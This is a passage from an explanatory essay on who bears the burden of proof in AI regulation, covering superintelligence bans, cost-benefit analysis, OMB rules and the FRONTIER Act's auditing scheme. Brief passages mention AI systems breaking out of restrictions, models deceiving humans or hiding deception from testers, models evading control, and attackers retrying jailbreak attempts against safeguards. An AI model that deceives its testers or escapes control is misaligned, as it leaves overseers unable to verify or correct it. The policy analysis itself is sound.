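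Tomasik's other example is bleaching paper with chlorine, which produces dioxin, a potent carcinogen. Suppose a new bleach works as well and costs the same, but has different by-products that nobody has studied. They are probably less toxic than dioxin, so paper mills should switch at once. If a rule made them wait for proof of safety, they would keep producing dioxin. Many AI decisions are like this. If a bank already uses a lending model with known errors, it will keep making those errors while it waits for proof that a replacement is safe.

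Tomasik acknowledges that this is an argument against the popular "better safe than sorry" version. It wouldn't undermine Steel's position, and it doesn't remove the burden of proof, which still depends on the starting probability of harm and the ratio of costs.

Weighing expected values can also justify a lot of caution. Tomasik thinks it does for unprecedented technology, such as molecular nanotechnology. If the technology works, people can enjoy it for a very long time, so a delay loses little of the benefit, whereas a disaster might be permanent. Less careful groups may develop it first, but Tomasik would rather address that through something like arms control than by racing them. This argument supports much the same conclusion as Taleb's without assuming an infinite loss. However, it is only as good as its guess about how much harm delay does, and someone who is ill now may think the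 harm is large.

### The innovation principle

Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin defend the opposite default in a 2019 report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Under their "innovation principle", governments should let new technologies go ahead and add safeguards where necessary, because most of them benefit society and pose modest risks. Thierer explicitly puts the burden of proof on critics, who can't just suggest that an AI system might be risky but must prove it with a cost-benefit analysis that counts what a restriction would take away.

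The best argument for this default is that engineers discover many of a complex product's failures only when people use it. They then fix those failures, so later versions are cheaper and safer. A rule that blocks the early version therefore also blocks the improvements that would have followed. The rule may not provide much protection either, since regulators can only write rules against harms they have thought of. Thierer cites nuclear power and advanced aviation as technologies that American regulation prevented from improving in this way. Castro and McLaughlin list ten drawbacks of precaution for AI, among them slower development, higher prices, lower quality and a weaker position against China.

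This argument has some merit, since OpenAI found some of its long-running model's failures only through internal use. But OpenAI learned from a small group of users and could suspend access when things went wrong. Trial and error works when errors are survivable and correctable, which may not be true of a model whose weights are public.

Thierer would rely mainly on remedies after the fact, such as lawsuits, recalls and consumer protection law. These work reasonably well for a faulty shopping assistant but less well for harms larger than any company could pay for, and they leave injured people to prove their case from files the developer holds. Requiring developers to keep records would make this easier without blocking any release. Maarten Herbosch, in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, recommends documentation and clear accountability as safeguards that do little to hinder innovation.

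Thierer's position is also less absolute than its slogan, "innocent until proven guilty". He accepts the most extreme controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb", and he puts autonomous weapons in that category. Read literally, the "or" means a harm could qualify by being catastrophic even if it wasn't highly probable, in which case some frontier models might qualify too. Thierer and a moderate defender of precaution could agree about most AI products and disagree mainly about which systems are the exceptions. Kaivanto's three zones lead to a similar view.

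The claim that most innovations are beneficial justifies a low starting probability of harm for a system picked at random, but not for one that its own makers describe as possibly catastrophic.

### Two proposals to ban superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a one-sentence statement about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work. The signatories want a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time.

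This puts the burden of proof on the same party as the Wingspread statement does, but sets a much higher standard. Those who want to build superintelligence can't proceed if the evidence is inconclusive, or if most experts are persuaded but a large minority isn't. Even a system that every scientist thought safe would have to wait for public buy-in.

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that lawmakers in Britain and the United States have since proposed bans. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. Congress has not passed it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) bases the case for the bill on promises that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each made to stop or pause if their technology outran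 their ability to control it. Sanders and Casar point to recent incidents in which AI systems broke out of their restrictions, and conclude that Congress should enforce the promises.

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. An early summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that merely "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks. According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), the version they introduced covers systems that beat people in most domains, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department. They would have to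 submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The bill's most far-reaching part may be its ban on AI systems with "precursor" traits, which are characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. Any one of six traits is enough for a system to be banned. They include the capacity to deceive humans and the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen points out that the sponsors described today's models as able to automate such research, so by their own account the bill would outlaw systems already in use.

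That affects whether the bill counts as a reasonable precaution. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supports it because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong", according to his statement in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). His reasoning is close to Gardiner's, which requires that people be content with what the cautious option guarantees. They might be, if a ban left them with today's AI and ruled out only something far more powerful. If the precursor clause also bans today's AI, the guaranteed minimum is much lower, and ITIF's (2026) objection that a ban would sacrifice medical and scientific progress is stronger.

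### What evidence could lift the bans

The scientific consensus that the 2025 statement calls for would be hard to reach, because nobody could lawfully build a superintelligence to test. Researchers would have to rely on evidence from weaker systems. They could show that they consistently predict how well a control method will work on the next, more capable generation. They could also build models with hidden dangerous aims and show that outside testers reliably find them. Neither would settle what happens when a system is much more capable than anything tested, or when it recognises that it is being tested. The statement would allow this work to continue, since it would prohibit only superintelligence. A law would also have to name someone to judge whether a consensus exists, which the statement does not do.

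Public buy-in is easier to measure, and it may depend on the science. *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) includes a poll in which 64% of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI at least until someone proves it safe, while 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

Under the Sanders–Casar bill, safety evidence would matter much less at first, because the pause would end when the government had hired staff and written rules, regardless of any test results. If Congress declined to fund the responsible department, the pause could last for years, while a hurried department could end it with lax rules. Developers' evidence would start to count when they applied for approval, and the department's rules would largely determine how convincing it had to be. Those rules might be slow to change. Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte survey that found 68% of US federal regulations had never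 been updated.

For a system with a precursor trait, the useful evidence would show that the trait is gone. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but it is very difficult to show that a model can no longer deceive anyone, because testers would also fail to elicit deception from a model that deceives well. The ban could also hinder testing. Reason notes that it covers developing and possessing such systems, so unless Congress exempted research, it would seem to forbid the models that laboratories deliberately make dangerous to check whether their tests work.

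No evidence would lift the bill's ban on superintelligence. A developer could argue that a particular system falls outside the definition, and in a criminal trial the prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that it falls inside. But even a developer who could show that a superintelligence was perfectly safe would need Congress to repeal the law. Castro and McLaughlin distinguish policies that treat AI as "too dangerous unless proven safe" from those that treat it as "too dangerous to allow". The 2025 statement belongs in the first group, but the ban belongs in the second, so the ban doesn't really assign a burden of proof to developers.

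In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) says he could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years, until regulation and alignment improve, but he opposes a ban that is permanent and unilateral. Steel's tests support both objections. If an American ban only meant that another country built superintelligence first, it would risk the harm it was meant to prevent, which is presumably why the bill also directs the government to seek international agreements. A ban with conditions for lifting it has the same effect as a permanent one if superintelligence can never be made safe, but lets people benefit if it can. The main reason to prefer a permanent ban is distrust of whoever would decide that the conditions had been met, which is understandable when the companies asking for that decision have so much money at stake.

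## How cost-benefit analysis works and whom it obliges to do the sums

Thierer wants anyone who proposes restricting an AI system to support the proposal with a cost-benefit analysis. A government could also require one from the developer before release. Both analyses would cover the same gains and losses, so the method doesn't determine who carries the burden of proof.

### The method, step by step

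A hypothetical rule would require companies to run a hospital trial before selling AI software that reads chest scans. The figures in this example are invented, except for the value placed on a death. An analyst starts with the baseline, which is what would happen without the rule. Here, hospitals would buy the software untested. The analyst then lists what the rule would change. Trials cost money and delay good products, but they keep some faulty ones away from patients.

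The next step is to attach probabilities. Suppose that without the rule there is a 30% chance each year that faulty software is in use, and that it would cause 40 deaths in such a year. If the trials caught all of it, the rule would prevent 12 deaths a year on average. Suppose also that delaying good software causes five deaths a year and the trials cost $60 million a year.

To compare deaths with dollars, analysts use the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, scaled up to one death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the current American figure. The department updates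 the figure for prices and incomes; for 2012 it was $9.1 million. At $14.2 million each, preventing seven deaths on balance makes the rule's benefit $99.4 million a year and its net benefit $39.4 million.

Analysts discount later effects, so they count for less. At a rate of 7% a year, preventing a death 30 years from now is worth about $1.9 million today, compared with $5.9 million at 3% and $7.8 million at 2%. The rate therefore matters a lot if an AI system brings quick benefits and slow harms. American guidance from 2003 uses both 3% and 7%. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees these analyses, replaced those rates with a default of 2% in November 2023, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. In January 2025, the White House ordered OMB to restore the 2003 guidance (White House, 2025).

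A positive net benefit is not enough to recommend the trial rule, because an alternative might have a larger one. Suppose hospitals could run new software alongside their radiologists for a month before relying on it. If this check cost $15 million a year, caught three-quarters of the faulty software and caused one death through delay, its net benefit would be $98.6 million. The trial rule's benefits exceed its costs, but the analyst should still recommend the cheaper check because its net benefit is larger.

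The last step is to vary the uncertain inputs. If the yearly chance of faulty software were 20% instead of 30%, the trial rule would lose $17.4 million a year, while the cheaper check would still gain $56 million. An official who could choose the cheaper check wouldn't need to know which probability was right.

### When nobody can supply the number

Often nobody can estimate the yearly chance that the software is faulty. Break-even analysis calculates how large such an unknown number would have to be for a rule to be worthwhile. The trial rule breaks even if the chance is about 23%. An official may be able to say that the true chance is well above or below 23% without being able to estimate it.

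The same approach works for effects that have no accepted price. If a rule costs $10 million a year and protects the medical privacy of two million people, it breaks even if that protection is worth $5 a year to each person. Most officials would find that easier to judge than the value of privacy in general. The B/(B + L) limit on the tolerable probability of danger is also a break-even figure.

Break-even analysis is little help when its result falls in the middle of the plausible range, as 23% does here. It is also less useful for extreme catastrophes, where the break-even probability may be too small for anyone to judge.

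### How institutions add a burden of proof

Suppose the cheaper check proves impractical, and experts agree only that the chance of faulty software is between 20% and 30%. The trial rule could then lose $17.4 million a year or gain $39.4 million. Cost-benefit analysis doesn't specify how to decide such cases, so an institution has to add a rule for them.

The American rule comes from the White House's *Executive Order 12866* (1993), signed by Bill Clinton. An agency must assess the costs and benefits of the available options, including "the alternative of not regulating". It may propose a regulation only after "a reasoned determination" that the benefits justify the costs. Barack Obama reaffirmed these requirements in another order (Federal Register, 2011), and Clinton's order still stands, with amendments from February 2025.

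An agency that wanted to require safety tests for AI models would therefore carry both the burden of production and the burden of proof. It would have to submit its analysis of any significant rule to an office within OMB for review. If it couldn't justify the rule, the rule would fail and developers would go on releasing untested models. Donald Trump's January 2025 order also requires an agency to identify ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one. A rule could therefore fail because the agency couldn't find ten to repeal, even if the rule's benefits far exceeded its costs.

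Benefits can "justify" costs even if nobody can quantify them, as the order explicitly allows, so the standard of proof is looser than it may sound. The Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* describes the analysis as one of several inputs to a decision. Agencies often do it badly. Hahn and Sunstein complain in *A New Executive Order for Improving Federal Regulation?* that many give no adequate account of either costs or benefits. If a statute requires agencies to weigh costs and benefits, a court may throw out a rule based on a poor analysis, as one did in 1991 with most of an American ban on asbestos.

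Congress can also override the executive order, for example by requiring AI developers to pass a test before release, as drug companies must. Models would then stay unreleased by default, and the effects that are hardest to measure would count against the developer instead of the agency. The developer would have to argue that misuse of its model would be small, because misuse would be a cost of release, whereas the order leaves the agency to argue that misuse would be serious, because preventing it is a benefit of regulating.

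An agency with broad enough existing powers could try to impose such a test without a new statute, but it would first have to justify the test under the executive order. The agency would carry the burden of proof once, for the whole rule, and developers would then carry it for each model.

### The government's test for its own AI

For about a year, the US government required its own agencies to pass a test of this kind. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024) covered AI that affects people's safety or rights, such as software that helps decide who receives a benefit. An agency that wanted to use such a system carried the burden of proof, even if a private company had built it.

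The agency had to write an impact assessment that weighed the expected benefits against the risks. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks, the agency should not use the system. The agency also had to test the system in realistic conditions and show that the system would deliver its benefits with the risks sufficiently reduced. An office not directly involved in developing the system then had to review the file and ensure that the expected benefits outweighed the potential risks. The instructions for this review omit "meaningfully", so the reviewer's standard was apparently a little lower than the assessment's. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the system, but could ask OMB for an extension of up to a year.

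An agency's Chief AI Officer could waive any of these requirements for a particular system if meeting it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create "an unacceptable impediment ...". The officer could not delegate the decision, and had to explain it in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary where the law allowed. The first ground guards against wrongful refusal, since switching off a useful system can also hurt people. The second is easier to abuse, because the agency itself judges which of its operations are critical.

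In March 2025 a coalition led by the civil liberties group ACLU (2025) urged the Trump administration to keep these practices because they made agencies weigh risks against benefits. A month later, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, replaced the earlier memorandum. It keeps much of the paperwork but drops the requirement that benefits outweigh risks. For "high-impact" AI, agencies must still test the system before deployment and record its expected benefits, costs and the potential effects of using or not using it. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system lists any concerns, and an official then signs to accept the risk.

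The agency therefore keeps the burden of production, but it doesn't have to convince anyone that the system does more good than harm. The official can sign without making that finding, even if the reviewer identifies serious gaps. The signature does identify who is responsible. OMB wants agencies to place that responsibility at "the lowest appropriate level", which should speed up decisions but may leave them to someone with little power to refuse.

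Agencies must still stop using a high-impact system if they can't properly reduce its risks or don't follow the required practices. The two grounds for a waiver are unchanged, and the Chief AI Officer must certify each year that every waiver remains valid. The 2025 memorandum also exempts pilots of limited scale and duration if the Chief AI Officer certifies them. People affected should be able to opt out of a pilot "when possible", and the usual practices apply "where practicable".

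### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones has applied the same method to AI as a whole. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes everyone richer for as long as people run it but might kill them all. Running it for another year is worthwhile if

δ × v ≤ g,

where g is the extra growth in consumption, δ is that year's chance of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption per person. Jones starts with a value of a statistical life of about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That makes a year of life worth $250,000, or about six times annual American consumption of $40,000 a person. With growth of 10% a year, the AI is worth starting only if the yearly risk is below 10%/6, or about 1.7%.

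Jones tries annual extinction risks of 1% and 2%, and calls both figures "completely made up". In the model, people should never start the AI if the risk is 2%. If it is 1%, they should run the AI until they are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten times their annual consumption. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and people should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

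Jones's second model treats the danger as a single gamble at the start. It also allows for infinite consumption, and for medical advances that halve the death rate and so double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that people should accept.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
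|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more consumption. Longer lives justify far more risk, because to an individual, a death avoided through a cancer cure offsets a death from AI one for one. When Jones lowers the discount rate, which gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk in the last column rises above 90% for every value of γ, because many more future people count and they all live longer.

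These results depend on strong assumptions. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, but many people think extinction is much worse. The model also leaves out safety research and the option of waiting until the risk is lower, so its cutoffs apply to a choice between now and never. Jones notes that delay may be better as long as the risk can still fall.

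The choice of γ matters as much as the risk, and whoever does the sums chooses it. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, Jones suggests that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person. A developer with a γ near 1 could honestly report that a 30% chance of extinction was acceptable, while most of the people exposed to it would refuse anything above 2%. People in poor countries might accept more risk than people in rich ones, since extra income is worth more to them.

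### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that the probabilities are invented. In Jones's model, replacing one made-up figure with another changes the advice from 40 years of AI to none. Defenders can reply that anyone who makes a decision is acting as if the risk were above or below some level, and that the model makes this level explicit. Someone who accepts Jones's other assumptions and supports going ahead has to believe that the yearly risk is under 1.7%. Knowing this threshold is useful, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence about the actual risk, so the decision still depends on who bears the burden of proof.

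Some decisions don't need such precision. Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's output per person. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce existential risk from AI, even if future generations are given no weight. A government could spend that money without deciding whether developers should proceed.

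Other critics object to putting a price on lives. The Center for Effective Government's *Comments on OMB's Guidelines for Cost-Benefit Analysis* accept the method as useful but argue that its money values rest on contestable moral judgements and should not determine the decision. Defenders usually reply that the value of a statistical life is a price for small changes in risk, not a measure of what any person is worth. Governments also have to choose between protections, because money they spend on one isn't available for another.

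The defence is sound, but the critics are right that the figures involve moral choices. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, decided to value children's lives at twice the adult rate. The economist W. Kip Viscusi had told the commission there was "no sound rationale" for this, according to a Federal Register notice (2026). In February 2026 the commission returned to a single value for all ages, citing legal and fairness problems, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* (2026). An analysis of an AI toy could have reached opposite conclusions before and after that date from the same safety evidence.

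Another objection is that a total hides who gains and who loses. Suppose software for screening tenants earns landlords $100 million and costs rejected applicants $60 million. The total is a gain of $40 million, but nobody has to compensate the applicants. One remedy is to give more weight to gains and losses among poorer people. If each dollar the applicants lose counts double, the total becomes a loss of $20 million. OMB's 2023 guidance recommended such weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025, as Robinson recounts in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. Executive Order 12866 still lets agencies consider fairness, so an agency can object to the software's effects on applicants, but it has to argue the point separately from the total.

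## How an auditor can weigh many small benefits against a rare catastrophe

The gains and losses from tenant-screening software can at least be measured. The largest possible loss from the most capable AI models is a catastrophe that has never happened, while many of the gains are small conveniences for a very large number of people. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make this comparison a legal test. Under the bill, a developer's precautions are acceptable if they are "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits" of a model outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both.

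Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the bill in July 2026 as H.R. 9925, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before a House committee. Trahan has since produced a revised version without Obernolte's formal support. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count it among three serious frontier AI bills now under consideration. They also report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, so auditors may face the question before Congress votes.

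### What goes on each side

In the July bill, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must contribute by giving help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

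The comparison counts all of a model's anticipated benefits but only its catastrophic harms. If a model helped thousands of fraudsters rob pensioners of a few hundred dollars each, that harm wouldn't count, because no single incident would be large enough. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) defines intolerable risk much more broadly, to include large-scale discrimination and slowly accumulating damage. The narrower definition may be deliberate, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that states could still regulate how people deploy and use AI. But a verifier who finds that benefits outweigh catastrophic risk hasn't shown that the model does more good than harm.

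### What the verifier signs and what it can lose

The bill would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but points out that a laboratory could spend far more than $10 billion before earning any revenue, and so be exempt.

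The IVO assesses the developer's published safety framework, its governance, and how it monitors risks and responds to those it detects. It reports at least every six months, to the developer and the government at the same time. Its lead assessor certifies that the report is accurate and complete, that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that the work followed the regulations. The IVO's judgement of whether the benefits outweigh the risks appears in the body of the report, not in the certificate. The IVO makes that judgement again in a signed opinion on whether the developer's planned corrections are adequate.

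An unfavourable report does not by itself stop a release. The developer has 14 days to say how it will respond. The IVO is required to involve the Commerce Secretary, who can issue emergency orders, only if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill leaves AI companies to do the cost-benefit analysis themselves. That is true at release, although the IVO can contradict the company later. The bill sets no standard of proof. The phrase "adequate to ensure" suggests that doubt should count against the developer, but the developer can still release the model if the IVO has doubts.

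The burden on the IVO is clearer. The government must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified fail the benefit-risk test, unless the IVO shows that it identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and that the models failed because the developer did not make them. Fathom, a group that supports the bill, considers the power to revoke licences essential to keeping verifiers' methods up to date.

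The test will be hard to apply after a disaster, however. A model with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe may have passed the test properly and still cause one, while a model with a 10% chance may do no harm. Whoever decides on the licence has to work out what the probability was beforehand, and once a catastrophe has occurred, they will probably find it hard to believe that it was only 0.1%.

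An IVO would be immune from suits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The plaintiff would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and could not demand documents until the court had ruled on any motion to dismiss. People who lost only property could not sue the IVO. The reason for this immunity is that no auditing firm could pay for a $1 trillion loss, and few would take the work if they might have to. But with this protection, the main penalty an IVO faces is losing its licence.

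An IVO may therefore lose its licence if it is too lenient, but it may also lose its client if it is too strict, because the developer chooses and pays it. King expects competition to reward verifiers with a good record and notes that nobody wants a slow or incompetent one. But a client may also prefer a lenient one. The pressure towards leniency is probably stronger, because the client can leave this year, whereas the evidence for revoking a licence may take many years to appear or never appear.

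### One release decision

Suppose a new model is worth $100 a year to each of 100 million users, or $10 billion in total, and the only catastrophe it could cause would do $1 trillion in damage. If the choice is between releasing the model for a year and never releasing it, the benefits equal the expected damage when the chance of catastrophe that year is 1%, because 1% of $1 trillion is $10 billion.

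Usually the developer could also wait. Suppose three more months of work would remove the risk entirely, and the model will be obsolete a year from now, whenever it is released. Waiting costs a quarter of the benefit, $2.5 billion, so immediate release is worthwhile only if the risk is below 0.25%. This assumes the developer can't fix the model after release, for example because it has published the weights. If it could release now and install the same fix in three months, users would face only a quarter of the year's risk, and the break-even figure would return to 1%.

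If rival models already supply 90% of the benefit, the new model adds only $1 billion a year and the break-even probability falls to 0.1%. But the release also adds little danger if a terrorist could get equally good help from a rival model. Raman and colleagues recommend measuring any increase in risk against an appropriate base case, and an auditor should use the same base case for the benefits.

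The U.S. House of Representatives bill doesn't clearly do this. It excludes information only if people could find it in a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer apparently couldn't excuse dangerous output by showing that a competitor's model produces it too. The bill also refers to the model's anticipated benefits without specifying whether to subtract what rivals already provide. An IVO that counts all $10 billion will tolerate ten times as much risk as one that counts only the $1 billion the model adds.

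Suppose one group of experts puts the yearly risk at 0.01% and another puts it at 5%. The expected loss is either $100 million or $50 billion. An auditor who can't tell which group is right can calculate how much weight the higher estimate would need for the expected loss to exceed the benefits of release.

| Choice | Benefit at stake | Break-even probability | Weight on the 5% estimate that would tip the decision |
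|---|---|---|---|
| Release for a year or never | $10 billion | 1% | 20% |
| Release now or wait three months for a fix | $2.5 billion | 0.25% | 5% |
| Release for a year or never, with rivals supplying 90% of the benefit | $1 billion | 0.1% | 2% |
| Release now or wait three months, with rivals supplying 90% of the benefit | $0.25 billion | 0.025% | 0.3% |

In the first row, an auditor could reasonably dismiss the pessimists if they seemed less than 20% likely to be right, but in the last row that threshold falls to 0.3%.

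Auditors can also err by using the wrong kind of average. If the estimates of 0.01% and 5% deserve equal weight, the ordinary average of 2.5% is correct, because the expected loss depends almost entirely on the higher estimate. That average wouldn't justify release in any row, whereas the geometric mean, about 0.2%, would justify it in the first two.

### How far testing can narrow the range

Statisticians call the earlier limit, three divided by the number of clean trials, the rule of three. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, its chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the limit is about 3/n.

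The rule of three is useless when applied directly to catastrophes. A developer would need 300 independent years of use without a catastrophe to show that the yearly risk was below 1%, but models last for months. Auditors therefore have to break the catastrophe into the steps that would lead to it and test the ones they can.

Suppose that 20 groups a year seriously try to use the model to build a weapon, and that a group that gets past the safeguards has a one-in-100 chance of causing the catastrophe. To keep the yearly risk below 0.25%, the safeguards must fail against fewer than 1.25% of the groups. By the rule of three, 240 test attempts without a safeguard failure would be enough to show this with 95% confidence.

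The evidence file described earlier recorded two successful attacks in 400 attempts. The best estimate of the failure rate is 0.5%, which would make the yearly risk 0.1%. The 95% upper limit is about 1.6%, which would make the yearly risk 0.3%. The model therefore passes only if the auditor uses the best estimate.

Choosing between those two figures means choosing a standard of proof. The sum is meant to compare expected gains with expected losses, so it should use the average. An auditor who uses the 95% limit instead counts every gap in the evidence against the developer. Even after 400 trials without a failure, the limit is 0.75%, while the average is about 0.25% if every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start. Auditors should state which figure they used, because two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions from the same tests.

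A worse problem is that attackers can try again. If a group makes 100 independent attempts against safeguards that fail 0.5% of the time, it has a 39% chance of getting through at least once. With 20 such groups, the yearly risk would be about 8% instead of 0.1%. The auditor should therefore count whole campaigns by persistent attackers rather than single prompts, and getting 240 clean campaigns takes much more work than getting 240 clean prompts.

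Testing the model can't supply the other two numbers, the 20 groups and the one-in-100 chance. Those estimates come from intelligence agencies, historians of terrorism and biologists, who may disagree by a factor of ten or more. Testing can therefore reduce only the part of the uncertainty that comes from the safeguards.

### Self-driving cars, where both sides can be counted

Benefits and risks are much easier to weigh when the harms are frequent and the alternative is well understood, as with self-driving cars. Human drivers kill people at a known rate, so an auditor can compare deaths and injuries with and without the technology, and doesn't have to decide how much convenience is worth a life.

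Traffic deaths are so rare that it is hard to measure whether a self-driving fleet is as safe as human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. That would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

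In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves then compared allowing self-driving cars on the road once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the long run, the earlier release saved more lives under all the conditions they modelled, and in many cases it saved more than half a million. Cars that are slightly safer than human drivers start saving lives at once, and experience on the road helps to improve them.

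This strongly supports releasing an imperfect product, but it depends on knowing that the cars are 10% safer. RAND itself calculated that proving this from deaths alone would take billions of miles of driving. The study helps answer how safe a car should be, but not how sure a regulator should be that it meets that standard.

Injuries provide evidence sooner than deaths because they are more common. By June 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 96 million miles. The company's figures showed that the taxis had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 80% fewer causing any injury, than human drivers in the same cities. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would have had only about one death over that distance, so the figures showed little about deaths directly. But they gave a regulator good reason to think that a ban would lead to more injuries.

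Waymo could collect this evidence because cars mostly crash one at a time. A crash harms a few people, engineers study it, and the company changes the software. The record is much weaker evidence about a fault or hack that affects the whole fleet at once, because each of the 96 million miles was not an independent test of such an event. Most of the catastrophes in the FRONTIER Act are of this second kind. Billions of harmless conversations with a general-purpose model may provide no direct evidence about what would happen if a capable group attacked it.

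### When the worst cases swamp the sum

The calculation so far assumes that the catastrophe would cost exactly $1 trillion. The actual cost could be smaller or much larger, and the economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 that this uncertainty can prevent the calculation from giving a finite answer. His result, developed for climate change, is known as the dismal theorem.

The argument starts from limited data, which leaves people unsure how widely outcomes vary. Allowing for this uncertainty produces a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as they get worse. Standard economic models also assume that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. In the worst outcomes, that value can therefore rise faster than the probability falls. Multiplying the two for each outcome and adding up the results then gives an infinite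 total, so society should apparently pay almost anything to reduce the risk.

The tail matters even when losses are counted in plain dollars. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of damage above $1 billion, and this chance falls to one-fifth with each tenfold increase in the threshold. Damage between $1 billion and $10 billion then adds about $23 million to the expected yearly loss, and each further tenfold band adds about twice as much as the one before. The expected loss is about $160 million a year if the analyst stops at $1 trillion, but nearly $1.5 billion if the analyst stops at $1,000 trillion, and half of that comes from the last band.

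If each tenfold step is instead one-twentieth as likely, each band is half the size of the one before, and the total approaches about $43 million. Nobody has seen any of these events, so there is no data to determine whether a fifth or a twentieth is right.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in 2011 that the theorem holds only under special assumptions. One is that the loss becomes infinitely bad as consumption approaches zero. A society that believed this would spend nearly all it had to prevent the tiniest chance of such a loss, from asteroids or anything else, and no society does. Robert Pindyck argued the same year that fat tails don't necessarily justify more precaution than thin ones if there is a limit to how valuable an extra dollar can become. Weitzman did not want anyone to take the infinity literally either, but he argued that once an analyst sets a limit to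 make the answer finite, the answer may depend mostly on that limit.

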